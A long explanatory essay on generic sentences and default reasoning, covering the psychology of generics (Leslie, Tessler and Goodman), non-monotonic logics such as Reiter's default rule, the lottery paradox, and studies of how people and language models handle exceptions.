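Children seem to find generics easy, although linguists find them much harder to analyse than "all" or "some". Leslie and colleagues describe an experiment by Hollander, Gelman and Star, who asked questions such as "Do shoes have laces?", "Do all shoes have laces?" and "Do some shoes have laces?" Four-year-olds and adults distinguished the three. Three-year-olds answered all three the way adults answered the generic. They understood the words, because they could correctly say whether all the crayons were in a box, but they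 had difficulty applying "all" to a whole kind.

Adults also tend to remember statements about "most" members of a category as generics. Tessler and Goodman cite a study in which people who had learned that "most spiders shed their skin" tended to remember it as "spiders shed their skin." People who had learned the generic rarely added "most" when they recalled it.

Linguists have been less impressed by Leslie's view. Many of them analyse a generic as containing a silent word, usually written GEN, which works somewhat like "usually" or "typically", though they have no good explanation of why no language pronounces it. But *Genericity is easy?* (Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall, 2015) argues that the evidence for Leslie's view, including the argument from this missing word, is much weaker than its supporters think. "An echidna lays eggs" is generic and "an echidna lives here" is about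 one animal, yet both begin with the same two words, so if the generic is the simpler of the two, the reason can't be that it leaves something out.

### From a sentence to an expectation

Khemlani, Leslie and Glucksberg (2012), in *Inferences about Members of Kinds*, tested whether generics are related to what people expect of an individual. They told 29 participants what kind of thing something was and asked how confident they were that it had a certain property, which is close to a direct measure of a default expectation. For example, a participant might learn that an animal is a tick and then judge whether it carries Lyme disease.

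Participants estimated the prevalence of dangerous properties at 24% on average. Their average estimate was 60% for properties that most members have but for which people reject the generic statement, as with "Canadians are right-handed". Participants were equally confident about both groups of properties, though they should have been much more confident about the second if confidence depended only on estimated prevalence.

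Across all the items, estimated prevalence explained 58% of the variation in confidence. Adding people's agreement with the generic sentence raised this to 65%. So people's expectations about an individual depend mostly on how common they think the property is, and modestly on whatever else makes the generic acceptable.

Even the modest contribution is open to doubt. People are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs, so their prevalence estimates are noisy measures of how common they think a property is. If agreement with the generic is a second noisy measure of the same belief, the two together will predict confidence better than one alone, even if confidence depends only on how common people think the property is.

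The results for characteristic properties that only a minority have are harder still to interpret. Participants put their prevalence at 65%, although for a property such as laying eggs the true figure must be below half. Someone who thinks that 65% of ducks lay eggs has an ordinary statistical reason to expect that a given duck does. Her expectation might come from a false belief about frequency and owe nothing further to the nature of ducks. (It is still worth asking where the false belief came from, and the importance of egg-laying to ducks is a plausible source.)

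The dangerous properties are better evidence because participants knew they were uncommon. But equal confidence about the tick and the Canadian doesn't show which judgment is unusual. Danger may have raised people's confidence about the tick, or thinking of left-handed Canadians may have lowered their confidence about the Canadian.

### "All ducks lay eggs"

If generics are the mind's default, adults should sometimes interpret a sentence with "all" as a generic, as the three-year-olds did. Leslie and colleagues looked for this error by asking 56 people online whether they agreed with sentences such as "ducks lay eggs", "some ducks lay eggs" and "all ducks lay eggs". Each person saw only one of the three forms of any sentence.

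| Type of property | Example | Agreed with the generic | Agreed with "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic, most members | Tigers have stripes | 96% | 78% |
| Characteristic, a minority | Ducks lay eggs | 85% | 51% |
| Common but not characteristic | Cars have radios | 82% | 13% |
| Dangerous | Sharks attack swimmers | 77% | 14% |

People accepted "all ducks lay eggs" and similar sentences about half the time, but they seldom accepted "all cars have radios", even though radios are far more common among cars than egg-laying is among ducks. Danger did not produce the error either. People who agree that sharks attack swimmers know that not all sharks do.

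This last result suggests that people generalise differently about characteristic properties and dangerous ones. Tessler and Goodman mention a related finding that people generally agree that being striped is one aspect of being a tiger, but not that carrying malaria is one aspect of being a mosquito. Leslie and colleagues suggest that adults can safely treat "all" loosely for characteristic properties because a tiger without stripes is abnormal and rare. A shark that has never attacked anyone is normal, so treating "all" loosely for dangerous properties would often mislead them.

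Ignorance does not seem to explain why people accept sentences such as "all ducks lay eggs". Leslie and colleagues tested the knowledge of 40 more people, who rejected false statements such as "male ducks lay eggs" 84% of the time. That figure excludes cardinals, which the researchers dropped from all their results; 73% of people thought that female cardinals are red. People were no more likely to accept the "all" sentences when the facts were less well known. They accepted them 44% of the time for facts that over nine in ten people got right, and 38% of the time for the others.

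Taking the test first helped. People who had just considered male ducks and female lions accepted 32% of these "all" sentences, compared with 50% for people who took the test afterwards. Some of the people who accepted them had got the relevant fact wrong on the test. But on 19% of trials, people correctly denied, for example, that male ducks lay eggs, then agreed that all ducks do.

Another possibility is that people take "all ducks" to mean all kinds of duck, such as mallards and eiders. Or they may restrict it to the ducks that the sentence could sensibly be about, the adult females. People constantly restrict "all" and "every" in this way. In an example from the linguistic literature, someone who says "There was rhubarb pie for dessert. Everyone developed a rash" doesn't mean everyone on earth. On either reading, "all ducks lay eggs" is true, so people who agree with it aren't making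 a mistake.

To discourage these readings, Leslie and colleagues told another group how many of each animal there were, such as 431 million ducks, before asking about all of them. Acceptance fell to 30%. Another 16 people paraphrased each sentence. Only about 1% of the paraphrases mentioned kinds of an animal, such as kinds of duck, and 1.6% mentioned a smaller group, such as females. But 36% of the "all" sentences were paraphrased as generics, as the theory predicts.

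In the last experiment, people saw a statement such as "all ducks lay eggs" beside a true alternative, such as "some ducks do not lay eggs". They marked which they agreed with more on a scale from 1 (the alternative) to 6 (the "all" statement). The average was 3.56 for minority characteristics and 1.94 for sentences like the one about car radios. The 3.56 average combines two opposing groups, because most people were confident one way or the other.

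*A New Look at the 'Generic Overgeneralisation' Effect* (Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Stockall and Katsos, 2017) argues that Leslie and colleagues rejected the alternative explanations too soon. People often follow rules they can't report, so participants may have been thinking of kinds of duck without writing this down later. Giving participants a population figure doesn't stop them from restricting "all" to females, and may even encourage it by reminding them of biology lessons. Oddly, the knowledge test also raised acceptance of sentences such as "all tigers have stripes" from 70% to 90%. The test contained no questions about albino tigers, so it is unclear whether participants were aware of the exceptions.

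They also object to the choice of "all", which people use loosely. Someone who says of his clothes "I left 'em all down there" may mean nearly all of them. In work by Jönsson and Hampton that both sides cite, people judged it more likely that all ravens are black than that all young jungle ravens are, which can't be true if "all" means every single one.

People may accept the claim about tigers because they read "all" loosely, as "almost all". That does little to explain why they accept "all ducks lay eggs", since "almost all ducks lay eggs" is also false. The best alternative explanation is that they restrict the claim to female ducks. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall later tested restriction by placing sentences after a context that supported them, contradicted them or was neutral. They found that context significantly changed how often people accepted the universal claims, and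 concluded that restriction could account for a significant proportion of the supposed errors. However, they used sentences like the one about tigers, so restriction still needs to be tested on sentences like the one about ducks.

People may restrict "all ducks lay eggs" to female ducks, but they don't restrict "all sharks attack swimmers" to the sharks that do. They need a reason to treat one group as the relevant one, and knowing how ducks reproduce would provide it. Even if the linguists are right that nobody is making a mistake, what people consider characteristic could still be guiding them.

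### Language models and the same error

Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, tested whether language models confuse generic sentences, such as "birds can fly", with the corresponding "all" sentences, such as "all birds can fly". They first used a model to generate about 370,000 examples and exceptions for some 17,000 generic sentences. For "birds can fly", a sparrow is an example and a penguin is an exception. They found evidence of this confusion, and the models also had some difficulty reasoning about exceptions.

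A model could acquire this tendency without anything like Leslie's mechanism, because people write "ducks lay eggs" much more often than "drakes don't lay eggs". The result therefore shows that the pattern is present in language or easy to learn from it, but it is weak evidence about why people have this tendency.

Later work found a similar error in models' summaries of research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. A summary can turn a report that a drug helped the patients in one trial into the generic claim that the drug helps patients. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain such broad generalisations, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. People drop qualifications in a similar way when they remember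 "most spiders" as "spiders". Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the rates may be different now.

### A threshold that depends on the alternatives

Tessler and Goodman think that frequency can explain generics, provided that listeners compare a kind with other kinds. In their theory, "robins lay eggs" means that the prevalence of egg-laying among robins is above some threshold. "Some" sets the threshold at zero and "most" sets it at a half, but a generic leaves it open. "Tall" does the same, since the height that counts as tall is different for people and buildings.

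A listener who hears a generic has to work out both the prevalence $p$ and the threshold $\theta$. She uses Bayes' rule:

$$L(p, \theta \mid \text{generic}) \propto \mathbf{1}[p > \theta]\;P(\theta)\;P(p)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[p > \theta]$ is 1 if the prevalence is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. $P(p)$ is her prior belief, based on the kinds she knows, about the property's prevalence in an unfamiliar kind. Under $P(\theta)$, every threshold is equally likely.

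If the threshold can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance that a prevalence of $p$ exceeds it is simply $p$. The listener therefore multiplies the probability of each prevalence by the prevalence itself, then rescales so that the total is 1:

$$L(p \mid \text{generic}) = \frac{p\,P(p)}{\bar p}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prevalence she expected before hearing the sentence. To decide whether to endorse a generic, a person imagines saying it to such a listener and asks whether the listener would end up closer to the truth than if she said nothing. With $\lambda$ for how strongly she prefers the more informative option, her probability of endorsing it works out as

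$$S(\text{generic} \mid p) = \frac{p^\lambda}{p^\lambda + \bar p^\lambda}$$

Suppose a listener thinks that half the members lay eggs in 40% of animal kinds, and that none do in the rest. Before hearing "robins lay eggs", she gives a 40% chance to the true prevalence for robins, about 50%. The sentence rules out the kinds in which no animal lays eggs, so she becomes certain that half of robins lay eggs. The average prevalence she expected beforehand was $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the probability of endorsing the sentence is $0.5/(0.5 + 0.2)$, or about 71%. With $\lambda = 2$, it is 86%.

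The same formula with $\lambda = 1$ handles several of the awkward sentences. The averages for other kinds below are only illustrative.

| Sentence | Prevalence in the kind | Average in comparable kinds | Probability of endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins lay eggs | 50% | 20% | 71% |
| Robins are female | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Canadians are right-handed | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Kangaroos have spots | 5% | 20% | 20% |
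| Ticks carry Lyme disease | 1% | 0.1% | 91% |

"Robins are female" isn't misleading, but it tells the listener nothing, because she already expects half of any kind of animal to be female. Tessler and Goodman point out that people in an earlier study didn't reject this sentence outright and gave it an intermediate rating. The sentence about ticks tells her a good deal even though few ticks carry the disease, since hardly any other animals do. (This is close to the idea of cue validity.)

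The theory also explains why a listener can infer a higher prevalence from a generic than the speaker needs to believe in order to say it. If the listener thinks every prevalence of a property is equally likely, she expects 50% before hearing the generic and about 67% afterward.

This theory relies on the probability that the *next* member will have the property, which may differ from past frequency. If all nine justices of the US Supreme Court had even social security numbers, people would still reject "Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers", because they would give the next justice only a 50% chance of having one. Conversely, people accept "Mary handles the mail from Antarctica" if that is Mary's job, even if no such mail has ever arrived.

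Tessler and Goodman accept that people's ideas about the nature of a kind affect which sentences they endorse. They insist only that these ideas do so by changing how common people expect a property to be within the kind. Someone who believes that egg-laying belongs to the nature of ducks may therefore expect more ducks to lay eggs. This makes the theory more plausible, but also harder to tell apart from Leslie's. The theory also needs a set of comparable kinds, and choosing one isn't always easy. Canadians can naturally be compared with other nationalities, but it is less clear what to compare books with, and a sympathetic theorist could probably find a comparison that gives the right answer.

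### What would separate the theories

In *Generics and Typicality*, van Rooij and Schulz (2020) combine parts of both views. They think people accept a generic when the property is typical of the kind, meaning that the two are strongly associated and the association matters to people. A simple measure of association is the difference between the property's prevalence in the kind and in its alternatives. For ticks, using the figures in the table, the difference is only $0.01 - 0.001 = 0.009$, but Lyme disease is serious enough to make up for the small difference.

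Their account is one of bounded rationality because it includes a shortcut. People tend to judge how probable something is by how typical it seems. Someone who learns that a property is typical of a kind therefore overestimates how many members have it. This fits the estimates in the 2012 experiment fairly well. Participants estimated the prevalence of minority characteristics at 65% and of dangerous properties at 24%, and at least some of the true figures must be far lower.

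A revision of Leslie's theory also uses comparison. It keeps the idea that generics express a basic way of generalising, but adds that people generalise about a kind by contrasting it with a set of alternatives. Which alternatives count depends on psychological factors, including how salient they are. For instance, a birdwatcher comparing ducks with mammals would have no reason to think about drakes when she considers whether ducks lay eggs.

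All these theories can explain the duck examples, so the sentences that started the debate no longer help much in deciding between them. Experiments that change one factor at a time are more useful. One such factor is how common the property is in other kinds. If changing it affects people's judgments while the prevalence in the kind itself stays the same, Leslie's original rules are incomplete, since they leave out other kinds. Tessler and Goodman tested this with causal claims about invented cases, such as "Herb X makes wugs sleepy", and found that changing people's background knowledge changed which claims they endorsed. Their model predicted people's answers closely, and simpler models did less well.

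Danger also affects which generics people accept. Psychologists told people what share of lorches, an invented animal, had a given property. People sometimes accepted a generic about purple feathers when only 10% or 30% of lorches had them, and they accepted generics more readily when the property was dangerous or distinctive. Because the participants knew the prevalence, mistaken beliefs about it can't explain the difference.

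Leslie predicts this result directly, as do van Rooij and Schulz. Tessler and Goodman can still explain it if people assume that dangerous properties are rare in other animals, because a 30% prevalence is then more informative. To test this explanation, an experimenter could tell people how common the property is both in lorches and in every comparable animal. If danger still made a difference, comparing prevalence across animals would not be enough to explain the result.

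The third test, which bears most directly on default expectations, is what people expect of an individual. On Tessler and Goodman's account, a person may accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" because it is informative, while giving the next tick a 1% chance of carrying the disease. Once her beliefs about prevalence are known, whether she accepts the generic should therefore not help predict what she expects of an individual tick. The rise from 58% to 65% in the 2012 experiment is only weak evidence against this, because people's estimates are so noisy.

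The evidence so far suggests that defaults mainly track what people believe is common, which may differ from what is actually common. Ideas about what is characteristic or dangerous seem to affect defaults partly by changing those beliefs, and perhaps also directly.

### When overestimating danger is useful

A default that overstates how often harm occurs may still lead people to act sensibly. Suppose a hiker knows that she will pick up one tick on a walk. There is a 1% chance that it carries Lyme disease and, if it does, a 20% chance that it will infect her unless she finds it in time. Being ill would be as bad for her as losing two weeks, or 20,160 minutes. The average loss from not checking is $0.01 \times 0.2 \times 20{,}160$, or about 40 minutes. If a five-minute check would always find the tick in time, she should check.

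Suppose she thinks that 24% of ticks carry the disease. She would then expect to lose about 970 minutes on average by not checking. Her estimate is 24 times too high, but it leads her to check herself, which is the right decision. Someone who thought that ticks never carry the disease would be much closer to the true figure but would make the worse decision not to check.

Her exaggerated belief about ticks leads her to the right decision about checking for them, but it can mislead her when avoiding the risk means giving up more. Suppose she couldn't check herself for ticks and the walk was worth 180 minutes of her time. She should go, because the true risk is equivalent to losing only 40 minutes. But she would stay at home, because she overestimates the risk and thinks it outweighs the value of the walk.

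If she kept the frequency and the harm separate, she would get both decisions right, and an accurate estimate would work just as well for the check. An exaggerated default is therefore useful mainly to someone who has no time to weigh the two or doesn't know the figures. It is also more likely to be useful when the burden of the precaution falls on the person who takes it. Someone who avoids every Rottweiler because "Rottweilers maul children" loses little, but the same belief may keep the owner of a gentle one from finding a flat.

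## How a default gives way to an exception

Someone hears that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety flies. Then she learns that Tweety is a penguin and takes the conclusion back. Her earlier beliefs that Tweety is a bird and that birds generally fly are still true.

Ordinary deductive logic cannot represent this change of mind, because its conclusions survive any addition to the premises. "All birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" imply that Tweety flies, and they go on implying it if someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this property monotony. If $\Gamma$ and $\Delta$ are sets of sentences and $\vdash$ means "implies", then

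$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \varphi, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \Delta \vdash \varphi$$

Reasoning with default expectations breaks this rule, so logicians call it non-monotonic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), the first such logics appeared in the late 1970s, when a few computer scientists tried to formalize everyday reasoning as classical logic had formalized mathematical reasoning.

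### Reiter's default rule

One of them was Raymond Reiter. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default rule in his logic has three parts:

$$\frac{\gamma : \theta}{\tau}$$

The prerequisite $\gamma$ is something the reasoner must already believe. The middle part, $\theta$, only has to be consistent with her other beliefs, and $\tau$ is the conclusion. For birds, the rule is

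$$\frac{\text{bird}(x) : \text{flies}(x)}{\text{flies}(x)}$$

To apply it to Tweety, the reasoner goes through three steps:

1. She checks the prerequisite. Tweety is a bird, so it holds.
2. She checks whether anything she believes implies that Tweety doesn't fly. Nothing does.
3. She concludes that Tweety flies.

Now she learns that Tweety is a penguin, and she already believes that no penguin flies. The prerequisite still holds, but the second step fails, so she no longer has grounds for the conclusion. The rule is unchanged, and she can still apply it to the next bird. If she had never heard that penguins can't fly, learning that Tweety is one would not have changed her conclusion.

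### Why not list the exceptions?

We could keep deductive logic by writing every exception into the rule, but nobody could complete the list, as with the law about chairs. In a 1982 address, Marvin Minsky used the example of birds to argue that this made logic unsuitable for common sense. John McCarthy responded to the challenge in *A Bird Can Fly* (1982).

Even a complete list of exceptions would be of little use. Suppose it has 50 exceptions and the reasoner needs two seconds to rule out each one. She would spend 100 seconds on every bird, so she would still be analyzing case by case. If the bird were behind a hedge and she could only hear it, she couldn't rule out most of the exceptions at all, so she would never conclude that it flies. With Reiter's rule, she doesn't have to show that Tweety isn't a penguin. She can conclude that Tweety flies unless she has some reason to think an exception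 applies.

McCarthy's own method, circumscription, has the same advantage but works differently. The rule becomes "all birds that are not abnormal fly", and the reasoner assumes that no more things are abnormal than the facts require. To handle a new exception, such as a bird with its feet set in concrete, someone adds the fact that such birds are abnormal and leaves the rule unchanged.

### When defaults conflict

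So far, "no penguin flies" has been a firm fact. If "penguins don't fly" is only a default, two conflicting defaults apply to Tweety. If the reasoner applies the bird rule first, she concludes that Tweety flies, and this blocks the penguin rule. If she applies the penguin rule first, she reaches the opposite conclusion. Each stable set of beliefs she can reach this way is called an "extension", and Reiter's original logic doesn't rank the two.

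Later logicians added priorities among defaults. The best known is that a rule about a more specific kind overrides a rule about a more general one. Penguins are a kind of bird, so the rule that penguins don't fly overrides the rule that birds do. The principle also applies to exceptions to exceptions. Mammals normally don't fly, bats do, and baby bats don't, so a reasoner should expect that a baby bat can't fly. Reasoners should prefer the specific rule because it already takes the general kind into account. The evidence that penguins don't fly came from observing birds.

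The rule that the more specific default wins is less secure when members of the narrower kind only usually belong to the wider one. Adults are usually employed, and college students usually aren't. College students are usually adults, but some are 17. Most people would probably still expect a student to have no job.

Sometimes two defaults conflict and neither applies to a more specific kind. In the Nixon diamond, a standard example, Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A sceptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist, while a credulous one counts either answer as defensible. The credulous approach can help someone who has to act and wants to see her options before choosing on other grounds.

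Conflicting defaults can still lead to the same conclusion. Suppose Quakers are usually doves, Republicans are usually hawks, and both doves and hawks are usually politically active. Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so either line of reasoning suggests that he was politically active, though one relies on his being a dove and the other on his being a hawk. The philosopher John Horty suggests accepting such conclusions when they are valuable compared with the harm of being wrong, and avoiding them when an error would do serious harm.

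One default can also override another when neither kind is a subset of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Marilyn Ford that the order of firm and defeasible steps matters. Suppose most members of a choir are teachers, and all teachers have degrees. Suppose also that all members of the choir live in the village, and most villagers have no degree. The first pair of facts guarantees that most of the choir have degrees. The second pair doesn't guarantee anything about whether choir members have degrees, because the villagers without degrees might all be outside the choir. A reasoner should therefore expect a member of the choir to have a degree.

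### Facts that should change nothing

A default would be useless if every new fact overrode it. If heavy blocks are normally on the table and block B is heavy, we should still conclude that B is on the table after learning that B is red, or that another heavy block, A, is on the floor. Reiter's rule gets both cases right, because neither fact implies anything about where B is.

An exception to one default should usually leave the others in place. A dog with three legs is still probably hairy, and a penguin still has wings. Some logics fail here because they classify a penguin as an abnormal bird in general, which blocks the conclusion that it has any of the usual features of birds. Logicians call this the drowning problem.

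But some features do go together. Robert Koons proposes looking at causes. Strong forelimb muscles are connected with flying, so a reasoner shouldn't assume that a flightless bird has them. This works for ostriches but not for penguins, which need strong muscles to swim with their wings. A purely formal rule doesn't identify which features are connected. The reasoner needs to know something about what causes birds to have the features they do, just as she needs some knowledge of causes to predict that a balsa stage chair will break.

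### The cost of the consistency check

The second step of Reiter's rule is much harder than it looks. The reasoner has to make sure that her beliefs, taken together, don't imply that Tweety can't fly. She might believe that Tweety lives in the Antarctic house at the zoo, that every bird there is a penguin, and that no penguin flies. None of these beliefs alone implies that Tweety can't fly, but together they do.

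If she has 30 separate yes-or-no facts to consider, there are $2^{30}$ possible combinations of answers, more than a billion, and each further fact doubles the number. Clever methods often avoid checking them all. But in a logic that can express "all" and "some", no method is certain to finish. A systematic search will eventually find a proof that Tweety can't fly if one exists, but it may go on forever if none does, which is when the default is supposed to apply.

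Applying one default can also make another fail its check, so the reasoner has to test each rule against everything she will believe once she has applied them all. In effect, she must guess the final set of beliefs and then verify it. Some sets of rules have no stable outcome. For example, a rule might conclude "the shop is closed" whenever it is consistent to assume that the shop is open, but applying that rule removes the only condition that allowed it.

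Taken literally, a default meant to save effort could require an endless amount of it. In *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, Reiter and Criscuolo suggested a semantic network as a practical heuristic for the check. The network is a diagram that links kinds to one another and to their properties, and a program can follow these links instead of trying to prove that no contradiction exists. A travel agent takes a similar shortcut when she finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in her database and tells the customer that there isn't one. She assumes that the database is complete, which is a reasonable assumption for scheduled flights.

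People presumably use limited checks too, so they can miss defeaters they already know about. The visitor might know that her friend builds fake furniture for films and still sit on the chair because his job didn't cross her mind. An ideal reasoner would have withdrawn the expectation.

### Probability and the lottery

Probability theory handles Tweety without any special rule for exceptions. On the island described earlier, 72 of the 80 birds fly and none of the 8 penguins do. So

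$$P(\text{flies} \mid \text{bird}) = \frac{72}{80} = 0.9 \qquad P(\text{flies} \mid \text{bird and penguin}) = \frac{0}{8} = 0$$

When the reasoner learns that Tweety is a penguin, she doesn't have to withdraw the figure for the share of birds that fly. She uses the figure for penguins instead, so the more specific kind automatically takes precedence. To ignore an irrelevant detail, such as a ring on a bird's leg, she also has to assume that ringed birds fly as often as others. The Nixon diamond is also unresolved, because the share of pacifists among Quakers and the share among Republicans don't determine the share among people who are both.

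The main difficulty comes when someone wants to turn probabilities into plain beliefs to reason from. An obvious policy is to accept anything with a probability of at least 0.99. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win.

| Claim | Probability | Accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 will lose | 0.999 | Yes |
| Tickets 1 to 10 will all lose | 0.990 | Yes |
| Tickets 1 to 11 will all lose | 0.989 | No |
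| All 1,000 tickets will lose | 0 | No |
| One ticket will win | 1 | Yes |

Suppose a person accepts any claim with a probability of at least 0.999, and a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. She accepts of each ticket that it will lose. If she can combine the beliefs she accepts, she must conclude that every ticket will lose, although she also accepts that one will win. The philosopher Henry Kyburg published this problem, known as the lottery paradox, in 1961. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because a lottery with 10,000 tickets leads to the same contradiction at a threshold of 0.9999.

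Kyburg's solution was to stop combining accepted beliefs freely. This avoids the contradiction, but the reasoner can no longer use many of her beliefs together as premises, which was the main reason for accepting them. She could instead accept nothing and keep only the probabilities, but then she would have to carry them through every step of her reasoning.

A low threshold causes problems even without a lottery. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, vegans are usually environmentalists, and vegan environmentalists usually avoid palm oil. Suppose "usually" means "more than half the time", and 9 of 12 vegans are environmentalists. If 6 of those 9 avoid palm oil and the 3 vegans who aren't environmentalists eat it, both statements are true. But exactly half of the 12 vegans avoid palm oil, so it is false that vegans usually do. A chain of defaults can therefore lead from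 true premises to a false conclusion.

The "more than half" threshold works if each possible state of affairs is more probable than all the less probable ones combined. Take-the-best similarly requires each cue to outweigh all the lesser cues combined, as with the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. A fair lottery falls far short of this condition because all its outcomes are equally likely.

Default logic avoids the contradiction in the lottery, but it leaves a sceptical reasoner unable to conclude anything about a particular ticket. Suppose she has a default for each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose. She can apply any 999 of these defaults, and then the remaining ticket has to win. This gives 1,000 extensions, each with a different winner, so no ticket loses in all of them. Drawing no conclusion may seem reasonable for lottery tickets, since people hesitate to say before the draw that they know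 a ticket will lose.

The sceptical approach seems much less reasonable for chairs. Suppose a hotel has 1,000 chairs and the manager tells a guest that exactly one, nobody knows which, has a hidden crack and will collapse. A sceptical reasoner must stop expecting any of the chairs to hold. But each chair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing, and on the figures used for the visitor's kitchen chair, inspecting one was worthwhile only if that chance was above 1 in 360, so the guest should sit down without inspecting the chair. Reasoning with probabilities works better here because it lets her rely on a chair without being certain it will hold.

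### Defaults as claims about what is normal

Another approach is to read "birds fly" as a claim about what is normal, not about how many birds fly. A conclusion follows by default if it is true in the most normal situations in which the premises are true. Situations can be ranked, with 0 for the most normal. In one method, a situation's rank depends on the most serious default it breaks, and breaking a default about an unusual kind, such as penguins, is more serious than breaking one about birds in general.

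| Situation | Default it breaks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Tweety is an ordinary bird and flies | None | 0 |
| Tweety is an ordinary bird and doesn't fly | Birds fly | 1 |
| Tweety is a penguin and doesn't fly | Birds fly | 1 |
| Tweety is a penguin and flies | Penguins don't fly | 2 |

If the reasoner knows only that Tweety is a bird, the most normal situation is in the first row, so she expects Tweety to fly. Once she learns that Tweety is a penguin, only the last two rows remain. She now expects Tweety not to fly, because that is the more normal of the two situations.

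This method has a flaw called the drowning problem. A penguin without wings breaks both "birds fly" and "birds have wings", but the two violations are equally serious, so its rank is still 1, the same as that of a penguin with wings. The reasoner therefore can't conclude that Tweety has wings. A later method solves this by also counting broken defaults. A wingless penguin breaks one more default than a winged one, so the reasoner expects Tweety to have wings.

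A deeper difficulty is explaining where the ranking comes from. If a situation is normal because it is common, the account needs frequencies after all. If it is normal because it fits people's defaults, the account can't explain why people have those defaults. Appealing to the nature of the kind, as Leslie does for ducks and eggs, raises all the questions about what generic sentences mean. The ranking is more useful for describing how defaults fit together than for explaining where they come from.

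Logicians have defined default inference using normality, degrees of surprise, degrees of possibility and probabilities extremely close to 1. All four definitions lead to the same core rules, so for many purposes the choice between these accounts isn't very important. Under one of these rules, cautious monotony, a reasoner shouldn't withdraw a conclusion after learning something she already expected. This rule replaces full monotonicity, which default inference lacks. For example, if birds normally fly and normally have feathers, then birds with feathers normally fly.

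People seem to follow at least some of the core rules. In four experiments listed on PhilArchive, Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter tested three of them and found that people's inferences agreed relatively well with the theory. Under one of these, the "and" rule, if birds normally fly and normally sing, then they normally do both.

### How people treat exceptions

In 1989 the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems, with answers that researchers generally accepted, so that anyone with a new logic could test it. The answers came from the researchers' own intuitions. Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, gave everyday versions of the first four problems to 80 psychology students. In one, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, but the Craftsman drill is on the workbench. The textbook answer is that the Black & Decker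 drill is in the cabinet, because one misplaced drill has no bearing on another.

The students gave the textbook answer only 58.5% of the time. In 10% of their answers they expected the second object to behave like the exception, and in nearly 18% they said they couldn't tell. They gave the textbook answer 76% of the time when they knew only that the first object wasn't in its usual place and had been told of no special similarity between the two. This fell to 45% when they knew where the first object was and what the two had in common.

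Students' answers also changed when each object broke one of two defaults. For example, heavy blocks are normally red and on the table, but one heavy block is off the table and another isn't red. Students answering for themselves applied the defaults only 44% of the time, perhaps because they thought an object that is odd in one way is likely to be odd in others. Students deciding what a robot should conclude chose "can't tell" more often on this problem. Elio and Pelletier named this the Asimov effect, after the science fiction writer.

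In a pilot study, half the participants gave a definite answer to a version of the Nixon problem, and they split evenly between the two possible answers. The preferred answer in every non-monotonic theory of the time was "can't tell".

In a second study, *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions* (1996), Elio and Pelletier tested which similarities matter. They told people that medical journals are usually in the health sciences library but that one, *Cardiac News*, is in a departmental reading room, then asked where to find another journal, *Drug Developments*. Some participants also learned that both journals were Canadian monthlies with light-blue covers. Others learned that both were expensive, that graduate students used them daily and that copies had gone missing.

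| What the two objects share | Applied the default | Expected another exception | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing mentioned | 70% | 12% | 7% |
| Superficial features | 54% | 18% | 3% |
| Features that could explain the exception | 45% | 19% | 21% |

(The figures cover all four stories in the study, and the remaining answers were of other kinds.)

People with an explanation for the exception applied the default least often, which seems sensible. If librarians moved one journal because people kept stealing it, they may well have moved another that people also steal. If one of six matching chairs collapses because the glue has failed, there is reason to trust the other five less. The drop for superficial features is harder to defend, although Elio and Pelletier acknowledge that participants may have found those features relevant.

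The textbook answer is right about blocks A and B because the problem gives no hint of why A is an exception. In everyday life, people often know or can guess the reason, and can use it to decide which other cases to doubt. The studies were small, but they suggest that exceptions can be evidence about similar things, a possibility the benchmark answers rule out.

### Should logic follow people?

Pelletier and Elio (1997) pointed out in *What Should Default Reasoning Be, by Default* that artificial intelligence researchers justified their work on default reasoning by how well people do it, yet used no data on what people do. Ford (2005) notes that psychologists seem to share this high opinion of people's ability.

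Elio and Pelletier argued that the conclusions people draw in default reasoning define what an artificial reasoner is supposed to achieve. In deductive logic, by contrast, the right answer is still right even if most people get it wrong. Most philosophers have avoided psychologism, the view that logic depends on how people think, since Gottlob Frege attacked it in the nineteenth century.

In *Applied Logic without Psychologism*, Wheeler rejects the idea that logic supplies norms for reasoning as such, and instead values it as a general language for representing things. On a view like this, a mismatch between a logic and how people reason doesn't refute the logic, though it may show that someone has applied it to the wrong task.

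Both sides have a point, because the experiments contain two kinds of disagreement. When people use the theft of one journal to predict where another is, they have noticed something missing from the benchmark, and the theory should change. But when half of them give a definite answer about a Republican Quaker and split evenly between the two answers, those who answer agree with one another no more often than coin tosses would, which would be an odd basis for a logic. Data on what people conclude can reveal problems that a theory fails to address, but researchers still have to ask whether those conclusions tend to be true.

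### Language models on the textbook patterns

In an early test, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024, *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*) asked seven open-weight language models whether statements such as "birds fly" were true. Once a model had agreed, they told it that penguins don't fly and asked again. A person would normally still agree, because "birds fly" tolerates exceptions. All seven models agreed significantly less often after hearing the exception.

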